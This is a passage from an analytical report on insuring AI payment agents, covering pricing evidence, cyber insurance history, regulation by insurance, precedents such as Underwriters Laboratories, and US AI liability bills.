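Only the insurer that puts the chance of fraud at 2% necessarily thinks the hotel group's agent is more dangerous than the first insurer does. The cost of capital can distort the calculation most. Covering the shared defect in full would add almost $15,000 to each premium. Someone working backwards from that higher premium would infer a 5.3% chance of fraud, although nothing about the hotel group had changed.

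### Low prices

A policy may be cheap because it covers very little. If the kitchen wholesaler pays $1,000 for $25,000 of cover, it pays 4% of the limit, compared with the hotel group's 2.3%. The insurer may therefore have assumed a higher chance of a claim when pricing the cheaper policy.

A narrow trigger has a similar effect. Suppose a policy pays only when an agent skips a required approval, and one in five bad payments happens that way. The insurer could charge a fifth of the price of full cover, even though the agent loses just as much money.

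Insurers may also charge less to win customers. A placement leader at the broker Marsh told Dyson (2026) that cyber insurers compete hardest for first-time buyers. An insurer new to AI has another reason to charge less, because its early customers supply the claims data it lacks.

Silent AI cover is an extreme case. A crime or cyber insurer that has never asked whether a customer uses an agent charges nothing extra for the agent's mistakes, but that doesn't mean anyone estimated the risk and found it negligible.

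### Why insurers exclude rare losses

Home insurance usually covers burst pipes, which are common, and excludes war, which in most places is rare. Insurers can price frequent losses because they have plenty of examples, and can use a deductible to leave small losses to the customer. They are more likely to exclude a loss they can't estimate or one that would affect many customers at once. Sometimes an exclusion only means that another policy covers the loss. For example, general liability policies usually exclude car accidents because businesses buy separate motor insurance.

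Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, assessed generative AI against nine long-established criteria for whether a risk is insurable. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets their results as showing that generative AI fails three outright: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and insurers' ability to see how customers manage the risk.

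Jia and colleagues rate AI as failing on frequency because they found too little data on similar losses for an insurer to calculate a rate, not because AI goes wrong too often to insure. They expect enough losses in the medium term, but acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

The wording of an exclusion can indicate why the insurer added it. Excluding only failures at model suppliers suggests that the insurer fears many claims at once. If the exclusion covers every use of AI by anyone, that suggests the insurer hasn't tried to distinguish dangerous uses from safe ones. Frequent small losses are more likely to lead to a high deductible than to an exclusion.

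### Cyber prices after the ransomware surge

Cyber insurance is a test of how closely prices follow risk. Insurers raised prices sharply in 2020 and 2021 after a surge in claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The following figures cover insurers based in the US and come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The averages are total premiums divided by the number of policies.

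| Year | Cyber premiums | Policies in force | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |

The average premium nearly tripled in two years, but it is only a rough measure of price because it also rises when customers buy larger policies. More than half the policies in 2024 were small additions to other policies, and these brought in only 4% of the premiums.

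Prices responded to risk, but late. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) acknowledges that premiums lag behind the cost of claims. The loss ratio was above 50% during the surge. It then averaged between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. Customers who bought at the 2022 peak therefore paid more per dollar of claims than those who bought during the surge.

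Prices then fell while claims increased. According to the broker Howden, cited by the NAIC, global cyber insurance prices have fallen 22% from their mid-2022 peak. The number of claims reported to US insurers rose almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000. Premiums were therefore a poor measure of cyber risk that year. *Best's Market Segment Report*, from the insurance rating agency AM Best, attributes the 2024 fall in US premiums more to pricing than to any change in exposure. Insurers could also cut prices because their loss ratios were still comfortable.

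The number of claims isn't a perfect measure of danger either. Insurers had closed 28,555 of the 2024 claims without a payment and 9,941 with one.

In 2025 the US loss ratio rose to 53%, the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Lower prices alone can have this effect. If an insurer pays $48 in claims for every $100 of premium and then cuts its prices by 10%, the same claims produce a loss ratio of 53%. But some claims also grew in 2025. The average cyber claim doubled to about $4.4 million among Chubb's policyholders with revenue of at least $1 billion, while it remained stable for small businesses, Insurance Journal reports.

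Results also vary greatly between insurers. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers in 2024, Beazley's loss ratio was 9% and Starr's was 96%. A good or bad year at one AI insurer would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of AI agents.

### What underwriters and businesses were asked

Trout and colleagues suspect that insurers are underestimating AI risk, which would make current prices too low. Their evidence is that nearly half the underwriters in the Lloyd's survey thought policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while one in five businesses in Deloitte's survey reported mature governance of agents. The details of the two surveys make this gap hard to interpret.

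The underwriters' survey received 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). Respondents chose from 65 loss scenarios and judged whether policyholders' safety procedures were good enough for each one:

| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases | 45% |
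| Adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss | 37% |
| Inadequate | 18% |

"Nearly half" refers to the 45%. Adding the 37% who gave a more limited endorsement would make the underwriters look even more confident.

The survey defined AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars, and none of the four scenarios in the published analysis involved an agent making payments. The Lloyd's Market Association also analysed scenarios with as few as six responses, and the results for system outages are nearly all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests eight responses. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI and have few claims to learn from.

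That difficulty matters more than the 45% for interpreting prices. If underwriters don't know which customers use agents, their premiums can't reflect how well those customers control the agents.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior business and technology leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects. The survey covered 24 countries and ran in August and September 2025. Of these leaders, 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. But only 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately, and a company that barely uses agents has little reason to develop mature governance for them.

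Deloitte doesn't report how many companies with mature governance were also at least moderate users. If all of them were, about nine in ten of those users had mature governance, but the share could be as low as zero.

The underwriters and the business leaders could both be right. The wholesaler might have no formal governance model but a strict daily limit at its bank, which an underwriter could reasonably consider adequate. To test this fairly, researchers could ask underwriters and their own policyholders about the same agents, then compare both sets of answers with technical test results.

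### What buyers say they would pay

Businesses that are willing to pay high prices for cover might consider the risk serious. In a February 2025 Geneva Association survey, reported by Jia and colleagues, 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers saw a need for generative AI cover, and over two thirds of the 600 said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey included 100 buyers in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. All worked for organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years.

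Respondents were asked how much extra they would pay as a share of their organisation's current insurance costs, but the question didn't describe a policy, limit or exclusions. If the hotel group spends $300,000 a year on insurance, an extra 10% is $30,000. That would easily buy the policy with the $250,000 fraud sublimit, but not the $34,500 policy without one. A respondent who agreed to 10% could have had either policy in mind.

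The researchers call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms also believed their current insurance already covered generative AI risks, so some respondents may have offered to pay extra for cover they thought they had.

The survey is more useful as evidence of adverse selection. Businesses that used generative AI more often, or had experienced severe failures with it, were keener to buy insurance. Frequent minor failures didn't necessarily increase demand. An insurer that expects its applicants to be riskier than average would raise its price even if the typical business were fairly safe.

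### A retreat or an ordinary correction

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", because they are excluding it instead of setting conditions for covering it. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The specialist policies that cover AI have limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while some lawsuits over AI involve billions.

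Trout and colleagues call the exclusions a "healthy market correction". Insurers wrote the older policies before AI agents existed and never charged for the risk the agents create, so excluding it protects those lines of business from losses. But Trout and colleagues don't think exclusions are enough, because customers still need cover from somewhere.

New exclusions would appear under either interpretation, so what insurers do next is better evidence. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe insurers that restore AI cover under defined conditions or develop separate AI policies. CSIS itself reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. It also describes the filings as giving insurers an option to exclude AI, which they might not use.

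The lawsuits that CSIS cites, over copyright and a teenager's suicide, have little to do with payments. For ordinary payment losses, "correction" seems a better explanation than "retreat", because general liability policies rarely covered these losses and a few insurers are now offering to cover them. For a failure at a model supplier that affects thousands of customers, "retreat" is more accurate, since even supporters of AI insurance recommend excluding it for now. Trout and colleagues believe that large businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. If limits are still around $50 million by then, the evidence that insurers are retreating will be much stronger.

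### Data that would settle it

The most revealing evidence would be quotes for the same agent with different permissions. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) suggests that premiums may come to depend on permission controls, approval thresholds and audit trails. A broker could check by asking several insurers to price $250,000 of fraud cover for one agent with three different settings. These answers are invented:

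| What the agent may do | Insurer that prices permissions | Insurer that ignores them | Insurer that avoids AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare payments for a bookkeeper to send | $1,500 | $6,000 | No quote |
| Pay known suppliers, up to $20,000 a day | $2,500 | $6,000 | No quote |
| Pay anyone, with no daily limit | $9,000 | $6,000 | No quote |

If most insurers refused to cover even the agent that can't send money, that would suggest they were retreating from insuring AI agents. If they all charged about $6,000 regardless of permissions, their prices would be very little help in judging the risk of any particular agent.

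Premiums for different limits would help distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Suppose the first $250,000 of cover costs $5,769. If another $250,000 costs the same, the insurer probably expects nearly every fraud to exceed $500,000. If it costs a fifth as much, the insurer probably expects most frauds to stay below $250,000. If no insurer will sell the second $250,000 at any price, insurers may be worried about shared failures or may not trust their own estimates.

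Loss ratios would show whether past prices were too high or too low, but they can mislead when the worst losses are rare. For the insurer with 1,000 customers, half of expected losses come from a shared defect that has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year. In a year without the defect, the insurer's loss ratio would average about 22%, which looks very profitable. In a year with it, claims could reach 43 times premiums. The insurer has about a 95% chance of going ten years without the defect, so a decade of excellent results wouldn't prove that it had charged enough.

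## Judge whether insurance requirements can serve as safety standards

A premium can change how an agent's owner behaves even if it measures the agent's risk poorly. If the hotel group can get a cheaper policy by phoning suppliers before its agent pays a new account, it may start calling them. Some people hope insurance will influence behavior the way safety rules do, and a few want to make it compulsory.

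### Four ways to impose a safeguard

| Route | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer refuses cover without a safeguard | It won't insure a payment agent unless the bank caps its daily payments | Another insurer doesn't ask |
| An insurer gives a discount for a safeguard | It takes 25% off the premium if staff phone suppliers | The safeguard costs more than the discount |
| A customer's contract demands insurance | A restaurant chain buys only from wholesalers that insure their agents | The customer files the certificate without reading the policy |
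| A law demands insurance | A state requires $1 million of cover for every payment agent | Nobody sells suitable cover, or businesses buy the weakest policy the law allows |

All four work best if the business that can fix a problem also pays for the losses it causes. The kitchen wholesaler bears most of the losses from its agent, but it didn't write the software. The agent's operator could add a check for duplicate invoices, but its contract caps its liability at $6,000, so the operator and its insurer would pay at most $6,000 of the loss from a $40,000 duplicate payment.

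The law may extend liability further. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new AI rules, but it is unsettled whether AI developers or their customers are responsible for the harm an agent causes (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several states have bills that would make companies pay for financial losses caused by misleading answers from their customer service bots (MultiState, *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*). Those state bills would give the wholesaler's insurer more reason to examine its refund agent, but wouldn't necessarily affect the operator.

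The insurer also has to know that a safeguard reduces losses. It can be fairly confident about a daily limit at the bank, because the limit works even if the agent fails completely. It knows much less about safeguards such as a filter for suspicious invoices. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need a period of frequent, labour-intensive audits to learn which controls reduce claims.

Someone then has to verify that the safeguard exists and stays on. A bank can confirm a daily limit by letter, but it is harder to confirm that a bookkeeper phones every supplier.

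Finally, a threat to withhold insurance works only on a business that needs it. Most people can't get a mortgage without home insurance, but the wholesaler can run its agent uninsured or buy from another insurer. An insurer that charges $5,769 and requires phone calls may lose the customer to one that charges $5,500 and requires nothing. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and industry bodies to set minimum requirements, because competition weakens individual insurers' demands when insurance is easy to get.

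### What a 25% discount is worth

For the hotel group, a 25% discount saves about $1,442 a year on the $5,769 policy with a $250,000 fraud sublimit, and $8,625 on the $34,500 policy without the sublimit.

An audit could easily cost more than that. A web search found no published price for an AIUC-1 audit, so the figure used here, $20,000 a year for testing and auditing the agent, is invented. At that price, the smaller discount would cover 7% of the bill and the larger one 43%, so neither would justify the audit.

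The cost looks more reasonable if the agent's operator pays for one audit and all its customers benefit. Fourteen customers with the cheaper policy would together save just over $20,000. But the customers would get the discounts while the operator paid the auditor, so the operator would have to recover the cost by raising its prices or winning new business. Trout and colleagues expect early buyers to accept a heavy audit burden partly because a certificate helps them gain customers' trust, which may be worth much more to an operator than the discount.

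Phone calls are cheaper. In the earlier example, they cost the hotel group $5,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1.5 million fraud from 1% to 0.2%. This is what the calls are worth to the group with different insurance:

| Insurance | Fall in the group's own expected loss | 25% discount | Total value of the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $5,000 deductible | $40 | $8,625 | $8,665 |
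| Deductible and $250,000 fraud sublimit | $10,000 | $1,442 | $11,442 |

The calls are worth making in every row, but the group has the strongest financial reason to make them when it has no insurance. If the calls cost $10,000 a year, an uninsured company would still gain from them, while one with only a deductible would save money by stopping.

Without the discount, the calls would be worth just $40 a year to a company with only a deductible. A discount that gave full credit for the reduced risk would be worth $27,600, more than twice what the calls save an uninsured company, because the premium includes the insurer's expenses and other loadings. Whether insurance makes this company more careful therefore depends on how much credit the insurer gives.

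### Private regulator or damage control

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue make the best-known argument for regulation by insurance in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers can sometimes regulate risky behaviour better than governments or courts, because insurers have more information and lose money when they misuse it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every covered loss the customer avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its premiums and attract more customers.

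On this view, the table leaves out an important possibility, that an uninsured hotel group might never discover that the calls are worth $12,000. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in a shorter version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, that policyholders know which precautions they take but often can't tell how much each one reduces the risk. Insurers see many more losses and can advise customers as well as charge them, as when workers' compensation insurers show employers how to reorganise a workplace.

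Insurers may also pay for precautions that mostly help other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter for finding stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so drivers buy fewer transmitters than would be best for everyone, and insurers have often offered a 20% discount to those who install one. Similarly, once a payment agent has sent the hotel group's money to a fraudster, the group gains little by reporting the fraudster's account number, but an insurer with 1,000 customers could warn all of them to block the account.

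Ben-Shahar and Logue also think liability insurers regulate products better than the victims' own insurers do. A manufacturer's liability insurer studies the product's design and quality controls, while a health insurer rarely knows which products its customers use. For AI agents, this suggests the operator's insurer should inspect the software, although the $6,000 cap gives it little reason to.

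Other legal scholars think these hopes are too high. They accept that deductibles, discounts and inspections reduce losses, but say these measures mostly undo the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. They say reducing losses below what they would be without insurance is much harder. The hotel group's 25% discount fits this criticism, since it raises the value of the calls from $40 to $8,665 but not to the $12,000 they were worth before the group bought a policy.

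*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares cases in which insurers succeeded and failed as regulators. The result depends partly on whether the people causing harm are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay what a court would order. Suppose a startup with $50,000 in the bank runs an agent that could cost other businesses $2 million. The startup can't lose more than $50,000, so it has little reason to spend $100,000 on safety. If it has to buy $2 million of liability insurance, and the insurer charges less for a safer agent, it has a financial reason to reduce the risk of the larger loss. Insurance is most likely to be better than no insurance in cases like this.

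### Electrical safety and Underwriters Laboratories

Trout and colleagues' main precedent for safety standards is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Property insurers founded it in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Its mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to rely on it too. UL's standards weren't law, but electrical codes, regulations and court decisions gradually began to refer to them.

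In 1996, UL published a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking in a circuit. The US electrical code required the devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

That fall is weak evidence that insurance improves safety, because insurers no longer fund UL and the devices spread after a code required them. Wiring, appliances and the housing stock also changed over those 23 years. The history is better evidence that insurers can start an institution that later writes useful standards. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes many local governments have adopted, according to CSIS.

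A similar standard for payment agents would have to change much faster than one for fuses. AIUC-1 tries to keep up with quarterly revisions.

### Anaesthesia and the Closed Claims Project

Malpractice premiums rose for American anaesthetists in the 1970s. Their professional society and insurers then created the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential records of finished malpractice claims to find injuries that better practice could prevent.

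According to Trout and colleagues, deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. They say the project and mutual insurers are widely regarded as a major cause of this fall. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%.

This is stronger evidence than the electrical fires because it includes a plausible chain of events. The claims showed which injuries kept happening, doctors agreed on precautions, and lower premiums gave doctors a financial reason to follow them. But monitoring equipment, drugs and training also improved over those years. The project didn't begin until the mid-1980s, so it can't explain any earlier improvement.

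The change in the mix of claims is weaker evidence than it seems, because the severe share can fall without any deaths being prevented. If severe claims stayed at 56 a year while other claims rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would fall from 56% to 32%.

Insurers of payment agents could copy the method. If 200 claim files showed that agents most often made duplicate payments after a supplier changed its invoice layout, operators could test their agents on changed layouts. But an agent's software may be obsolete before the insurer has collected 200 claims. The project also had the support of a professional society that could advise its members on good practice, and businesses that run payment agents have no such body.

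### Cyber insurers and multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurers gradually agreed on some minimum security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. This is the closest precedent for refusing to insure an agent without a safeguard. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 by insisting on such controls earlier.

Trout and colleagues rely partly on loss ratios as evidence that careful insurers reduce losses. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of the group widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The researchers infer that the best insurers chose customers more carefully and helped them prevent attacks.

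There are simpler explanations. Any group of 20 insurers has a best five, even if they differ only by luck. And if ransomware raised every insurer's loss ratio by 40%, a 53-point gap would grow to 74 points without anyone getting better at preventing attacks.

A survey of German businesses is more persuasive. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and 250% across the economy. But the insured businesses may have had better security from the start, because careful companies buy insurance or because insurers reject careless ones. Rejecting a careless company protects the insurer without making the company safer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of multi-factor authentication.

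In a 2025 study described by CSIS, the academics Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and they set shallow security requirements that they enforced inconsistently. CSIS accepts this account but attributes the failure to a lack of ways to verify customers' security. It thinks AI insurers can avoid this problem by developing verification methods first.

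In the International Control Services case, the insurer challenged the customer's answer about multi-factor authentication only after a ransomware attack. Checking a requirement only after a loss may save the insurer from paying a claim, but it does nothing to stop the attack. An insurer of payment agents would do better to start with safeguards it can confirm beforehand, such as a daily limit at the bank.

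### Whether insured victims attract criminals

Insurance can also encourage crime. *Third-Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (2022) examines this effect, known as third-party moral hazard. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers may have financed the ransomware business by routinely reimbursing ransoms. Suppose criminals demand $100,000 from each victim, and 20% of uninsured companies pay but 40% of insured ones do. An attack then earns an average of $20,000 from an uninsured company and $40,000 from an insured one. Insurers' security requirements have to prevent at least as many attacks as the reimbursements encourage.

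The objection is weaker for payment agents. A ransomware victim decides whether to pay, and insurance can affect that decision. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice already has the money when the hotel group finds out, so an insurer's later reimbursement of the group doesn't make the fraud more profitable. Insurance could still help the fraudster by making the group less careful or less interested in helping the police. A deductible and a duty to cooperate with investigators address both problems.

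But if criminals took control of an agent and demanded money to stop it from sending payments, the ransomware argument would apply in full. An insurer could exclude ransoms while still covering stolen payments.

### Laws and bills from 2025 and 2026

The recent US measures in this table concern liability or independent checks. According to published descriptions, none would require a business to insure an AI agent, so there is no required amount of coverage to report.

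| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Lets the state license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot | Signed June 2, 2026; pilot starts July 1, 2027 |
| Ohio, House Bill 628 | Gives verified AI systems a legal presumption against liability for the harms the check covered | In committee in early August 2026 |
| California, Senate Bill 813 | Protects AI systems from some liability if a licensed private body certifies them | Introduced |
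| Vermont, H.792 | Sets liability standards for developers and deployers of certain AI systems | Introduced in 2026 and referred to committee |
| Great American AI Act | Makes AI developers with revenue above $500 million hire a licensed verifier | Federal discussion draft, June 4, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Federal draft, October 2026 |

The Vermont entry comes from the bill, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), whose statement of purpose mentions liability but not insurance. The law firm Steptoe (2026) keeps a list of state AI laws. As of August 3, the enacted laws on the list included safety and transparency rules in Illinois and New York and a measure on independent verification in Virginia. None of their titles mentions compulsory insurance, though a law can impose duties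 its title doesn't mention.

Supplier contracts are harder to survey because companies rarely publish them. CSIS says businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. A brief web search found no large buyer that publicly requires a policy for AI agents, but some may already require one in unpublished contracts.

Verification laws could still lower premiums. If a Connecticut court gives weight to an operator's verified status, the operator may be less likely to lose a lawsuit, and its insurer could charge less. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could use existing powers to encourage discounts for certified systems.

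### The four CSIS proposals

CSIS wants governments to make AI easier to insure. None of its four proposals would compel anyone to buy a policy.

The first is a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reports of routine failures and mandatory reports of severe ones. The second is a working group of state and federal officials that would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and map what businesses can no longer insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or leaves the question open. That deadline might be the most useful part for the wholesaler, which would learn before a loss whether its crime policy covers a deceived agent.

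The third is a government backstop for disasters too large for private insurers. CSIS prefers the US nuclear model, in which each plant's own insurance pays first and the whole industry pays next. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The law would have to define what kind of failure and how large a loss qualify, and who decides. Otherwise, insurers and the government could spend years in court over whether a payment model's failure qualified.

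CSIS's fourth proposal is to license independent organisations that verify AI systems, and to develop standards for them to use. The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and funded the CSIS report. One of Trout's co-authors also works for Fathom, so the two reports aren't fully independent support for the proposal.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, another of those co-authors, objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Like Zeltser, he compares this to credit ratings. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier would still want to keep its customers. An insurer could reduce this problem by choosing the verifier.

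The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey doubt that the market needs this much help. They argue that concerns about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop. CSIS answers that better data would help that market develop faster, and that a government backstop would cost nothing if it were never needed. But even an unused backstop could do harm, because insurers and AI companies might take more risks if they expected the government to pay for a disaster.

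### Proposals for compulsory cover

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio goes further, calling on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. But CSIS points out that nuclear insurance covers about a hundred US reactors at known sites under one regulator, while a single AI model may run inside thousands of unrelated businesses.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a system closer to car insurance. Regulators would require a minimum level of cover, and insurers would charge more for agents with greater agency, unless their owners added safeguards. An agent that can only prepare payments would then cost less to insure than one that can pay anyone.

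Compulsory insurance has worked in other fields. US states require employers to insure their workers against injury, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that raising premiums after accidents improved safety, especially at larger firms. Adjusting premiums this way requires frequent claims. If the hotel group expects one fraud in a hundred years, its claims record will be clean whether or not it is careful.

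Leaks from underground fuel tanks fell where filling stations had to carry private insurance, according to Probe International's research summary *Private insurance reduces environmental accidents*. Insurers charged less for tanks with safer equipment. An inspector can see what a tank is made of, and the owner can't replace it with a cheaper one overnight. But an AI agent's owner can change its payment limit in a minute, so the insurer would need to check far more often.

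### Objections to compulsory cover

Compulsory insurance could cost small firms far more than the risk it covers. Suppose a café's agent pays 500 invoices a year, with expected losses of $80. If an insurer spends $400 on assessing the café and issuing a policy, it has to charge at least $480, six times the expected losses. A law could exempt agents whose bank limits them to small payments, which would also give the café a reason to set such a limit.

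Suitable cover may also be unavailable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that specialist insurers cover only narrow, manageable AI risks and exclude systemic and catastrophic ones. If a law required cover for every loss an agent could cause, including losses from a fault at its model supplier, it might amount to a ban on agents. CSIS describes a similar effect in 2012, when Western governments sharply reduced Iran's oil exports by cutting off tankers' access to the insurance they needed to unload at most major ports. If the law instead accepted policies that exclude supplier failures, businesses could use agents legally but would have no cover for losses that might affect thousands of businesses at once.

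An operator can meet an insurance requirement on paper without reducing risk. If the law required only "$1 million of AI insurance", an operator could buy a cheap policy that excludes prompt injection and show regulators the certificate. A more detailed law could go out of date. Trout and colleagues warn that legislators might write into law a standard that is slow to change, easy to game or unrelated to the real risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and may encourage carelessness unless liability depends on proper checks of what the agent does.

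Insurers also have no direct financial reason to prevent harm they don't pay for. A supplier whose staff spend days correcting an agent's mistaken orders may never make a claim. Even when a fraud is covered, the insurer may pay for only part of the loss. Under the hotel group's cheapest policy, the insurer pays $250,000 whether a fraudster takes $300,000 or $1.5 million. A daily bank limit that kept the fraud to $300,000 would save the group $1.2 million but save the insurer nothing, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount for it.
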